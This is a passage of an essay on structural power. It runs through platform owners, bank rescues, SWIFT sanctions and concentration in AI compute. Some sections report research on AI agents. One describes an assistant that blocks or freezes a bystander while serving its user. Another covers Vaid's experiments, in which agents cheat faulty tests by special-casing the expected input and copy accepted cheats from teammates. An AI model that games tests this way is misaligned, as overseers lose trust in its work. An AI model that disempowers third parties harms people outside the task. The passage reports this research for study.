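An owner might change its interface to suit one large customer and unintentionally break many small developers' products. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied a similar problem with simulated people on a small grid. A user and a bystander each tried to reach a star, and in some versions they had to collect a key first. They were not competing, since each received their own reward and both could stand on the star at once. An AI assistant could move boxes but did not know what either person wanted. Yang and colleagues trained it to increase the user's empowerment or one of three simpler measures of the user's options.

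In one layout the user started in a corner behind a box. The assistant learned to push the box aside, which freed the user but blocked the hallway that the bystander needed. It could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way instead. It never pulled the box back, because its objective gave it no reason to.

The bystander also lost empowerment when the assistant could only push boxes, and when it had no body and could move any box on the grid. In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on, although its objective did not mention the bystander.

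Yang and colleagues generated 110 variations of the first layout to check whether these results depended on where the key and star were. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, so the assistant could not block it with the box.

Someone who watched only the user's score would have seen the assistant improve. The harm appears only when we compare the bystander's score under this assistant with its score under a different one. Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with one that acts at random, and in an appendix they define the bystander's loss as the difference between its scores under a trained assistant and a reference assistant. This is almost the same as the repaired measure, except that it compares two particular policies instead of searching for the best and worst available.

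They also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user then earned less. A measure can show that helping one person leaves another worse off, but someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

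The experiment does not show how common such conflicts are. Yang and colleagues designed the basic layouts by hand and say that disempowerment requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. Many platforms and standards are bottlenecks, but results from a grid with two people may not apply to markets.

### An offer that creates dependence

In Strange's example, oil-producing governments gained from royalties and then could not afford to lose them. We can model the same pattern by having the developer start without the platform. With their own tools, they can make any of four products, which gives them 2 bits. The owner then offers an interface that allows eight products, and the developer accepts it and gains 1 bit.

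Two years later the developer has stopped maintaining the old tools and can make only two products without the platform.

| When | Developer's power with the platform | Developer's power without it | Owner's power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the offer | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Two years later | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The developer's own score rises when they accept the offer and never falls, so an ordinary option measure would show only a benefit. But the owner's power over the developer has doubled. The repaired measure shows this increase because it includes the developer's position if the owner withdraws the interface.

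Goal-attainment power does not automatically discourage this kind of dependence. Heitzig and Potham say they would need to add to the design for their robot to reduce people's reliance on it. They suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will one day start to act at random, or even to minimise people's power. The robot would then have a reason to help people keep their old tools in working order.

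Binding promises could also help. Heitzig and Potham argue that their robot would make commitments where it could, because people can plan better when they know how it will behave. If our platform owner signed a contract that really prevented it from restricting the interface for ten years, it could no longer choose the restrictive interface during that time. The developer would keep 3 bits, and the owner's power over the developer would be zero until the contract ran out. The owner would lose power by giving up an option, whereas a driver in the game of chicken gains power by tearing off the steering wheel.

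### A convention with no owner

Suppose now that there is no platform, and a hundred developers exchange data in one of two file formats. The first format supports all eight products, and the second supports only two. If the developers all happen to use the second format, each has 1 bit. Each would have 3 bits if they all switched to the first, but a developer who switches alone sells nothing, because customers will buy only products that work with everyone else's.

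No developer can change another's options by switching alone, so the repaired measure gives each of them zero. Yet the choice of format makes a difference of 2 bits to every developer, which we can calculate by comparing the two formats directly, without attributing it to anyone. In Guzzini's terms, this comparison measures the effect of governance, while we use the repaired measure to look for someone with power over it.

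*Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* gives another example of influence that belongs to no player. A referee tosses a coin, everyone shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. Players who shout "heads" always win, so a careless calculation would attribute the win to the shout. The paper uses a diagram of which events depend on which others to attribute it to the coin instead. It concludes that variables can have an impact, not only players' actions, and a file format is a variable in this sense.

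Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed that groups of large language models can form conventions without anyone organising them. In each round, two agents from a group of 24 each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent could see its own last five rounds, but the instructions did not mention a group or offer a reward for agreement across it.

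The whole group nevertheless came to use one letter. This happened with all four models Ashery and colleagues tested, and in groups of up to 200 agents. Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even with models that had no measurable preference between them at the start.

Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. With no memory of earlier rounds, one model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, too close to half to count as a preference. After playing M and then Q and failing to match both times, it went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this built up as agents interacted, and groups tended to settle on M. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

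Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to find out how many it would take to overturn an established convention. It took between 2 and 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. The groups with the lowest threshold had 48 members, so one such agent was enough. Where the threshold was 67 per cent, no minority could overturn the convention. One agent may therefore be able to change a convention that arose without an owner, or it may take most of the group acting together, and we can't tell which by looking at the convention itself.

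Group size matters too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction between agents could amplify a model's biases, create new ones or override its preferences, and that the effect did not grow in proportion to the number of agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased slightly as groups grew.

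These experiments are good evidence that conventions can form without anyone setting them. They are less informative about structural power, because every letter was worth the same number of points and nobody's options depended on which one won, which is rarely the case with file formats and technical standards.

### When the framework changes what people want

So far, the frameworks have changed what people can do. Suppose instead that the platform owner always keeps the interface open but can feature any one of the eight products on its front page. Developers read the front page, decide the featured product is the one worth making, and make it. They could still make any of the others, so they keep 3 bits whatever the owner features, and the owner scores zero on the repaired measure.

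The owner's own empowerment is a much better measure here. The owner can bring about any of eight results, so its empowerment is 3 bits, the same as if it gave orders. Performative power also captures the effect. If developers would otherwise have spread evenly across the eight products, featuring one product changes what seven in every eight developers make. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* uses two separate measures for such cases, one for the person's power and one for how far the adviser could move the person away from what they would otherwise have done.

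A set of experiments with AI agents comes close to this case. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat by exploiting flaws in an automated check of their work. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. An agent could honestly submit a correct program and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty, or it could cheat, for example by writing a program that gave the wrong answer for the one input where the test expected it.

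Agents could cheat in every version of the experiment, so a list of their possible actions would be the same in each, but their behaviour differed. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. In one comparison, Vaid added a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and no such sentence. If we treat the choice as whether to include the sentence or leave it out, these rates give whoever writes the instructions only about 0.16 bits of empowerment over one agent.

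In other experiments, the agents had a shared file containing their teammates' earlier submissions. When the file contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. To separate the effect of the mark from that of the code, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

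Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, which the difference between labels supports. Or the file may teach agents a method that works, since every honest program in it failed. The agents' copying of rejected cheats supports this second explanation. If the file teaches a method, it increases what agents can do in practice, and a measure that allows for limited ability might detect this increase. Goal-attainment power could do this in principle, given an accurate model of how agents behave before and after they read the file.

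To see how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always worked honestly. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12 per cent after three rounds.

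The comparison between neighbours probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents also cheated for other reasons. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did after seeing an empty file. In the networks, the cheating did not continue on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Behaviour also varied by model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

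Vaid's networks contained no label or official approval, so the planted cheater affected its neighbours only by example. In the experiments with labels, whoever designed the check influenced every agent that read the file. A warning worked much better before the check had approved a cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent did when the file marked it as accepted.

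### What the repaired measure still misses

The repaired measure can still miss a framework's effect on people's options. Suppose one interface allows eight products that respect users' privacy, and another allows eight different products that depend on selling users' data. A developer has 3 bits with either, so the owner's measured power over the developer is zero. But deciding which kind of product can exist is what Strange meant by the power to decide how things are done. We could instead count the products that only one of the interfaces allows. We would then have to decide how much each difference matters, since replacing one bus timetable app with another is less important than removing every private messaging app.

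The score also depends on whom we treat as the setter. If two identical platforms both allow all eight products, neither has any power over a developer who can move freely between them. If the two owners agree to restrict their interfaces together, every developer loses 2 bits. A researcher who scored each owner separately would get zero twice and miss the cartel. Scoring every group of owners would reveal it, but twenty firms can form more than a million groups, most of which could never reach an agreement. The same problem arises with the developers who are stuck with a bad file format. They could change it together, but saying that they hold power would be misleading if they have no way to coordinate.

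The formula counts some actions that are not structural power. A burglar who locks a shopkeeper in a cupboard greatly reduces the shopkeeper's options, and an assistant that freezes a bystander does the same to the bystander's. We can require that the setter act through a lasting framework, but the formula does not include that requirement, so someone has to decide which actions qualify before applying it.

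The formula also ignores what a choice would cost the setter. An owner that earned nearly all its income from the six vulnerable products might go bankrupt if it restricted the interface. The formula would still give it 2 bits of power over each developer, because it could choose to restrict. We could leave out choices that would ruin the setter, or give them less weight, but we would need to know how much the setter would lose and how much loss it could bear.

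Even the basic calculation requires a set of scores for each of two frameworks. In the model, we can work out both sets from the same table. For a real market, we can usually observe only the framework in use and have to estimate what people could have done under another. The estimate is more reliable when a framework has failed or changed, as sometimes happens in a financial crisis.

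## Evidence from banking networks, bank rescues and payment systems

Social scientists who study world finance have rarely tried to count anyone's options. Some map who has lent to whom to find the countries that many others depend on. These maps can show which countries hold important positions, but not whether their governments have ever used them. Other researchers reconstruct what governments and banks did in a crisis. Their case histories can show a government using its position, though it is often hard to tell how much difference this made.

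### A hub and four spokes

In a hypothetical network of five banks, one bank, the hub, has an account with each of the other four, the spokes, which have no accounts with one another. A customer of one spoke can pay a customer of another only through the hub. If the hub closes, each spoke loses all four of the banks it could reach, whereas if a spoke closes, every other bank loses only one. Counting the banks that each bank can reach doesn't show this difference, because the count is four for all five.

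Researchers use measures of centrality to describe such differences between the members, or nodes, of a network. The simplest is degree, a node's number of direct ties, which is 4 for the hub and 1 for each spoke. Another is betweenness, which here is the number of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through a given node. The four spokes make six pairs, and the route between every pair passes through the hub, so the hub scores 6 and each spoke 0. If all five banks had accounts with one another, each would score 4 for degree and 0 for betweenness, so none would be more central than the others.

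Removing the hub works much like the repaired measure in the platform model, except that here we assume the hub closes. We don't ask whether its managers could refuse to serve a particular spoke, what they would lose by refusing, or how soon two spokes could open accounts with each other.

Hubs can form without anyone planning them. Suppose new banks join the network one at a time, and each opens one account with an existing bank. The probability that it chooses a given bank is proportional to the number of accounts that bank already has. The first newcomer is then four times as likely to choose the hub as any particular spoke. If it chooses the hub, the second newcomer is five times as likely to choose the hub as any of the original spokes. Network scientists call this process preferential attachment. Winecoff (2016), in *Why Is the U.S. Still So Important...?*, gives the example of Microsoft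 Office, which people keep using because they know their colleagues can open the files.

Preferential attachment alone would favour whichever country came first. *The Political Economy of Global Finance* (Oatley, Winecoff and colleagues, 2013) adds a second factor, fitness, meaning the qualities that attract investors to a country, such as sound regulation and a central bank that can rescue lenders. A fit country draws money early, and its busy markets then attract more, as with grain futures. It may stay at the centre long after others have become as fit. Oatley and his colleagues expect sudden change, as in an earthquake, once the gap between a country's position and its fitness grows too wide.

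### Where countries keep their money

To find out whether world finance has a hub, Oatley and colleagues mapped two networks. The first shows what banks in 24 countries held in one another's countries at four dates between 2000 and 2010, using figures from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. The second shows the foreign shares and bonds that investors in 68 countries held in 2009, using an International Monetary Fund survey. In the second network, a country has a tie to another if its investors held more than 7.5 per cent of their foreign portfolio there. Argentina, for example, has a tie to the United States, where its investors held over 80 per cent, but not to Australia, where they held less than 1 per cent.

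Both maps show a steep hierarchy. Of the countries in the IMF survey, 72 per cent had a tie to the United States and 35 per cent had one to Britain, while half of all countries received no ties. The banking map also shows the United States becoming more central between 2000 and 2008, as foreign banks put more money into the US market before it collapsed.

A high score on this map does not necessarily mean much power. If investors spread their money in proportion to the size of each market, any country with a tenth of the world's shares and bonds would receive a tie from nearly everyone. Luxembourg is one of the smaller European hubs, chiefly because so many investment funds register there. The money passes through to other countries, and few people would conclude that Luxembourg's government has power over them.

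The maps are more informative if they predict something. Oatley and colleagues argue that a network with one hub should withstand a crisis at the edge but not one at the centre, just as a thunderstorm in Wilmington, North Carolina, does not delay flights across the United States but one in Atlanta does. They compared three crises. In 1982 sixteen Latin American governments defaulted on debts worth 147 per cent of the capital of the eight largest American banks, yet no large American bank failed because of those loans. In the Asian crisis of 1997 several governments had to spend between 15 and 50 per cent of a year's national output to repair their banks, but only four American banks closed over the next fourteen months, which was not unusual. The American crisis of 2008, however, was followed by significant banking crises in 23 European countries.

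The pattern fits the theory, and none of the 116 other banking crises between 1975 and 2007 spread around the world either. But only one of these crises began at the centre of the network, in the United States. The United States also has the world's largest economy, so size alone would have led to the same prediction. The Latin American case also fits only loosely, as Oatley and his colleagues acknowledge, because it began with governments that could not pay their debts rather than with failing banks.

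If the theory is right, a country at the centre can do others great harm without meaning to. American mortgage lenders, for example, did not intend to harm Irish or Belgian taxpayers. Guzzini would call this power if some agent could have acted differently, and American regulators plausibly could have.

### Did the 2008 crisis weaken the centre?

Oatley and colleagues disagreed with the many commentators who expected the crisis to end American leadership in finance. Others had made similar predictions in the debate over lost hegemony that Strange joined in the 1980s. If investors had been abandoning the centre in 2008, they would have sold American assets in general. Instead, more capital flowed into the United States than out of it that autumn, and the dollar rose. Investors were selling mortgage securities and buying other dollar assets. Foreign banks were also among the largest borrowers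 from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes.

In *Structural power and the global financial crisis*, Winecoff (2015) tracked the banking network through the crisis using measures that give large holdings more weight than small ones and distinguish lenders from borrowers. The United States and Britain kept or increased their prominence. Continental Europe became less prominent, and Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa did not enter the core. Winecoff wanted to give Strange's idea a method because, in his view, she had an intuition about structural power but never developed a way to examine it.

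These results are good evidence that the American position survived, but weaker evidence for why. Oatley and colleagues say that no other country or region was fit to take over, since Europe had a debt crisis, Japan was reluctant to give the yen a larger role and China did not let its currency trade freely. These judgements are reasonable, but the researchers did not measure fitness separately. Without such a measure, it is too easy to explain any hub's survival by saying that its rivals were unfit.

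Later work covers more of finance. In *Enduring Structural Power?*, Kotarski and Fichtner (2025) examined ten financial segments, including portfolio investment, direct investment in companies and the foreign currency that central banks hold in reserve. They found that the English-speaking countries together gained some structural power on balance between 2008 and 2023. The European Union's power fell, while China's rose slightly from a very low level. They also calculated each region's share of the profits of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. They describe a feedback loop in which the large profits of American technology firms and the financial power of the countries where those firms are based support each other.

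The result depends partly on treating the English-speaking countries as one. Fichtner, in *Perpetual decline or persistent dominance?*, had earlier argued for grouping them because of their deep political and economic ties, including their joint intelligence work in the Five Eyes alliance. That is a good reason if their governments would act together. Otherwise, an investor whom Washington shuts out might turn to London, and a combined score would not show that alternative. The same problem arose with the cartel of platform owners.

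Kotarski and Fichtner discuss the challenges that Donald Trump's second administration has created for this position, but the network maps in their 2025 article end in 2022, before it took office. If the theory of sudden change is right, figures from a calm period are a poor guide to how close the system is to a break.

### How the United States caught up with Britain

Government debts show an earlier shift in the centre of finance, between 1913 and 1946. Records of about 3,800 loans and bonds cover 18 countries and colonies and 88 per cent of the debt that governments reported to the League of Nations. A borrower can be counted as dependent on a foreign country if at least 7.5 per cent of its debt came from there. Britain started well ahead by this measure, but by the late 1920s the United States had nearly as many dependent borrowers. The whole network then shrank as international lending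 dried up, even as the United States rose within it.

Ties on the debt map point to the country that supplied the money, while those on the portfolio map point to the country that received it. Centrality therefore reflects a different kind of dependence on each map, and a country may be central on one but not the other. A government that borrowed in London had to worry that lenders there would stop lending, whereas an investor who keeps savings in New York has to worry that prices there will fall or that the American government will freeze the account.

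The American economy had overtaken the British one by 1872, half a century before the United States matched Britain as a lender to governments. A statistical analysis of the debt network finds no reliable link between the size of a country's economy and the number of borrowers that depended on it. Naval and air power mattered much more. The analysis estimates that a country with all of the long-range naval and air power would be about 19 times as likely to attract a dependent borrower as a country with none. Earlier ties also made later ones more likely, as we would expect if lending reinforces itself.

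A navy could help lenders by making default riskier for the borrower. Between 1870 and 1913 the great powers answered more than 40 per cent of government defaults by imposing a blockade or taking over revenue collection. After President Theodore Roosevelt declared that the United States had a right to intervene in the western hemisphere, the extra interest that governments around the Caribbean had to pay on their bonds fell, evidently because investors thought these governments were now more likely to repay.

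These figures cannot prove that navies caused the ties. A country with worldwide investments has a reason to build a navy, so the ties may partly explain the navies. The sample also contains much of the British Empire but leaves out Mexico, Brazil and most French colonies. Colonies often borrowed in London because Britain ruled them rather than by free choice.

### Who needed whom in the bank rescues

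Case studies of the rescues after 2008 give more direct evidence of how power is used, because banks and governments had to bargain over terms. The banks' bargaining strength came from the damage their failure would do to everyone else. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* points out that countries with larger financial sectors had larger rescues relative to national output. Large banks may have been able to demand more, but large banking sectors also make larger losses, so the terms of the rescues are better evidence of power than their size.

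The British and American governments both wanted healthy banks, as well as failing ones, to accept public money. Gains on the healthy banks could help offset losses on the failing ones. Suppose a government invests 10 billion in a failing bank and loses 4 billion, and invests 10 billion in a healthy bank and makes 3 billion as that bank recovers. The government loses 1 billion overall, but it would lose 4 billion if the healthy bank refused the money.

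HSBC, one of Britain's largest banks, refused rescue capital from the British government. It could defy the government because it did most of its business outside Britain. No healthy large bank in the American market could credibly do the same, because it would need the goodwill of American regulators for years to come. Healthy banks therefore took part in the American rescue, and taxpayers shared in some of the gains when the banks recovered.

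This is why Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, treats structural power as mutual dependence between business and the state. Earlier writers stressed governments' dependence on the owners of capital but struggled to explain why business so often loses political battles. If dependence runs both ways, some firms and some states will have leverage and others will not. A bank's importance to the economy improves its terms only if the bank can manage without the government better than the government can manage without the bank. The repaired measure would not capture this, since it leaves out what the setter itself stands to lose.

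Banks may also gain by failing to organise. Countries with similar financial sectors, such as Ireland and Denmark or France and Germany, arranged their rescues differently, and Woll (2016) found that differences in lobbying could not explain this. Governments bore less of the burden where banks felt obliged to cooperate and contribute to the rescue, and all of it where banks took no joint action. Woll concludes that the structural power of finance is strongest when the industry remains "collectively inactive".

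Comparing similar countries makes this better evidence of an effect than a single case would be, although the countries in each pair still differed in other ways. It is less clear that we should call the effect power. A bank that stays away from a meeting may be calculating that the state will pay, or may not trust its competitors. Dowding would probably call the second kind of bank lucky. Following Abizadeh, we can ask what would have happened if the banks had wanted to share the cost. Banks in some countries did share it, and their governments paid less. So the banks as a group could affect the outcome, even if no single bank could.

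This kind of power can also decline while the banks stay large. After the crisis, British banks argued that holding more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would raise costs and reduce lending, but regulators made the rules stricter. Officials had grown more sceptical of the banks' warnings, the Bank of England had gained expertise and independence, and the public was paying attention. A threat to cut lending works only if the government believes it, which supports Strange's view that power over credit depends partly on power over knowledge.

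### Watching payments and shutting banks out

The best-documented use of a position in finance concerns SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication. SWIFT carries the messages in which one bank instructs another to make a payment, and it verifies who sent them, but it does not hold or move the money. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces how governments came to use this service to watch their adversaries and cut them off.

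In the early 1970s banks sent such instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, developed a faster system and hoped to sell it to other banks. Its competitors feared becoming dependent on it, so a group of European and American banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between London and New York. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, when it served about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The founders wanted to give their members a cheap service and avoid dependence on one hub, but SWIFT itself became a hub that banks depended on.

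Farrell and Newman describe two ways for a state to exploit a hub. The first is the "panopticon effect", in which a state that can demand a hub's records can see what its adversaries are doing. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone. The second is the "chokepoint effect". A chokepoint is a supplier or route that many parties depend on and cannot soon replace, as AI developers depend on a few chipmakers. A state that controls a chokepoint can deny others its use.

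Governments first sought to use SWIFT for surveillance. In 1992 an international body that combats money laundering asked for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data. SWIFT complied, partly because it kept a complete copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, which made the subpoenas hard to resist. For several years the Treasury secretly used the data to trace the financing of terrorism. When the programme became public, some Europeans objected on civil liberties grounds, but their governments came to accept it in return for a share of the intelligence.

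Excluding Iranian banks from SWIFT took more than one government. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other institutions in Iran used the network. In February 2012, a US Senate committee voted for a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it went on serving Iranian banks. The following month the European Union, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, prohibited such services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT then disconnected those banks, which its chief executive, Lazaro Campos, called "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

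For an Iranian bank, this was close to removing the hub from the network of five banks. The bank could still hold accounts, but it had lost the normal way of reaching thousands of partners at once. If the United States had only closed its own market, Iranian banks could have turned to banks in other countries. Farrell and Newman therefore argue that the power came from the network and not just from the size of the American economy. That is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, but it is plausible because almost no comparable services existed.

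The exclusion's effect is harder to judge. Iran made regaining access to SWIFT one of its main demands in the nuclear negotiations, and the 2015 agreement included it. But Iran was also under other sanctions, including restrictions on its oil sales, so we can't tell how much losing access to SWIFT contributed to its willingness to negotiate.

Farrell and Newman think the United States might have struggled to act against united European opposition in 2012, because SWIFT has its headquarters in Europe. Events in 2018 suggest that American pressure could nevertheless achieve a lot. President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to restore the restrictions, which the European Union opposed. SWIFT again cut off important Iranian institutions, though it said publicly that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. American pressure also led European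 politicians, including the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, to discuss whether Europe needed its own payment channels.

A central position in a network does not always let a government both collect information and shut other countries out. By one estimate, 70 per cent of the world's web traffic passed through Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia, and American firms dominated online services, so the United States was well placed to collect information. But it had no domestic institutions through which it could order those firms to shut other countries out of the internet. It had also committed to leaving online business largely alone, and American governments believed that an open internet served their interests. To exploit a hub, a state needs both legal authority over it and institutions that can use that authority.

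### Is centrality power, or a result of power?

Critics of the network studies could object that centrality in a map of investors' holdings is a result of power that lies elsewhere, not a measure of it. On this view, investors used London because Britain had a navy, and they use New York because the United States has a large economy and a powerful state.

The debt figures lend some support to the view that centrality results from a country's current resources, since countries with stronger navies and air forces tended to have more dependent borrowers. But countries with larger economies did not, and earlier ties predicted later ones even after accounting for a country's strength. Centrality therefore seems to have other causes too. Even if it were an outcome of power, it could still be used to measure power, just as a thermometer's reading measures temperature because it depends on temperature.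 According to a review of this research in Lawfare, the structure of a network can be both a cause and an effect, and its influence on the behavior of governments and firms depends on other conditions.

Those conditions are a more serious problem for centrality as a measure. No organisation was more central to payment messaging than SWIFT, yet it could not keep its records from the US Treasury or retain its Iranian members. The governments with authority over SWIFT had the power. HSBC got its way in Britain because of its business elsewhere. Ranking these actors by centrality alone would put SWIFT at the top and give no reason to expect HSBC to do better than other large banks.

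Oatley and colleagues treat influence as a function of centrality, which works as a first guess about where to look. To judge how much power a position gives, we also need to know who can give the hub orders, what they would lose if it refused service, and what the excluded parties could do instead. Financial data help least with the last question, because they record the ties people use and not the ones they could form. Suppose Europe had built its own payment channels before 2018 but banks had kept using SWIFT out of habit. SWIFT would have looked just as central, but Iranian banks would have had an alternative.

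## Who controls compute, platforms and standards for AI

The history of SWIFT suggests three questions about any framework: who sets its terms, who depends on it, and how quickly a user could leave. Market shares help answer the second question but are a much poorer guide to the other two.

### From gallium to data centres

Most AI models run on chips that the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Making the most advanced chips requires the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. TSMC then joins each processor to fast memory from one of three suppliers, a step called packaging. Earlier in the supply chain, other companies refine minerals such as gallium.

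Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration along this chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share. A market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, and a market with a single supplier scores 10,000. American authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

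| Stage | Participants counted | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Firms | 19% | 1,150 |
| Cloud services | Firms | 63% for the top three | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Firms | 74% for the top three | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Firms | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography | Firms | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
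| Cobalt refining | Countries | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

A company that can choose among a dozen suppliers of AI models still depends, several steps back in the supply chain, on one manufacturer of lithography machines. Akimitsu argues that public debate has focused on the models, which are the least concentrated part of the chain.

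The stages in the table are hard to compare directly because the index counts firms at some and countries at others. Treating all of China's gallium producers as one participant makes sense only if the Chinese government can direct them. For AI models, Akimitsu puts the index at around 490 if we count the organisations that develop them, but above 5,500 if we count countries, on provisional figures for 2026. By country, AI models are almost as concentrated as cobalt refining. The steep rise from cloud services to chipmaking is firmer evidence, since both figures count firms.

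A high score also does not show that the leading supplier can charge what it likes. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1 per cent to that cost. But a manufacturer cannot make the chip without gallium, so losing the supply is a greater danger to chipmakers than a price rise.

How soon buyers could find another supplier depends on why the first one became dominant. Akimitsu compared where minerals are refined with where the reserves are and found that geology explains little of the concentration in refining. China refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3 per cent of the reserves. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina and throw away nearly all the gallium. They could recover it by adding equipment, without opening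 a mine. However, Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, and an investor in a new plant has to expect to be undercut too. So an alternative supplier is possible within years, but probably only if a government guarantees it a market.

Replacing a chipmaker takes longer. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) recounts that Japan has committed more than 16 billion dollars of public money to Rapidus, a company that hopes to mass-produce advanced chips. In Shenzhen, a team of former ASML engineers has copied one of ASML's most advanced machines, but in June 2026 it was unclear whether the copy fully worked. Electricity also causes delays that no firm's market share explains, since a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

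ASML has no competitor for its best machines, yet it does not decide alone who may buy them. The machines contain American components, which lets Washington put pressure on the Dutch government over exports. As with SWIFT, governments hold much of the power that comes from the company's place in the network. TSMC's position also gives Taiwan some protection, because a Chinese attack would cut off chips that China and everyone else need. Taiwan therefore keeps the most advanced factories at home, drawing on what Strange calls the production structure for its security.

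In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Yet of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's data for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. This count doesn't measure how good or widely used the models are, but it suggests that a country can produce many frontier models with a small share of the world's compute.

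Most countries control very little of the compute or the platforms used for AI. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) distinguishes being able to use AI from being able to produce it. A country may have plenty of smartphones and well-trained engineers and still have no say in how the models its citizens use are built, or in the terms on which they can use them.

### Renting computers and models

Most organisations rent computing from a cloud provider, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 63 per cent of that market. The market's concentration index is 1,410, so it looks as if unhappy customers can switch providers.

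That is true on the day the customer arrives. Suppose three cloud providers each have a third of the market, and a hospital picks one of them. Over the next two years its programmers build everything around that provider's database, login system and storage, so that moving would take them a year. The index is unchanged, but the hospital has gone from three realistic choices to one. Market shares do not measure this kind of dependence, which the platform owner's offer also created in the earlier model.

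Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes a much larger customer in this position, the US government. The US Air Force runs its satellite control system on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's active contracts with the Defense Department were worth just over $1.5 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while the company's revenue in 2024 was $281.7 billion. Losing those contracts would barely affect Microsoft's revenue, but the department would struggle to replace the service. Common Wealth adds that customers who rent technology without access to its inner workings don't learn to run it themselves, so they become less able to leave. Google has given the US government a temporary discount of 71 per cent.

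Microsoft seems to have the advantage over the US government by Culpepper's test of which side can better manage without the other. But the value of their contracts understates how much Microsoft needs the government, which can also sue the company, regulate it and defend it against foreign taxes.

Customers can also send text to a finished model on the developer's computers and pay according to how much text it processes and produces. Switching to another model may require changing only a few lines of code, especially for customers of a routing service such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to whichever model they choose. Akimitsu's figures for model use come from OpenRouter, where the largest provider had a 19 per cent share in July 2026. These figures may make the market look more competitive than it is, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy.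 *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found that four products (Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot) accounted for more than 80 per cent of the adoption of coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer most customers generous terms, letting them build and sell products that use their models. But both companies restrict the use of a model's output to develop competing models. This doesn't affect an insurer with a chatbot, but a start-up that hoped to train its own model on Claude's answers has to find another way to do it. The restriction is a clear case of a platform owner deciding which businesses can exist on its platform. Rohozinski's *Sovereignty by Download* raises a further worry for customers outside the United States. The companies set the terms in California, but American law applies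 to them, and a president can change what foreigners may buy.

### A protocol that its owner gave away

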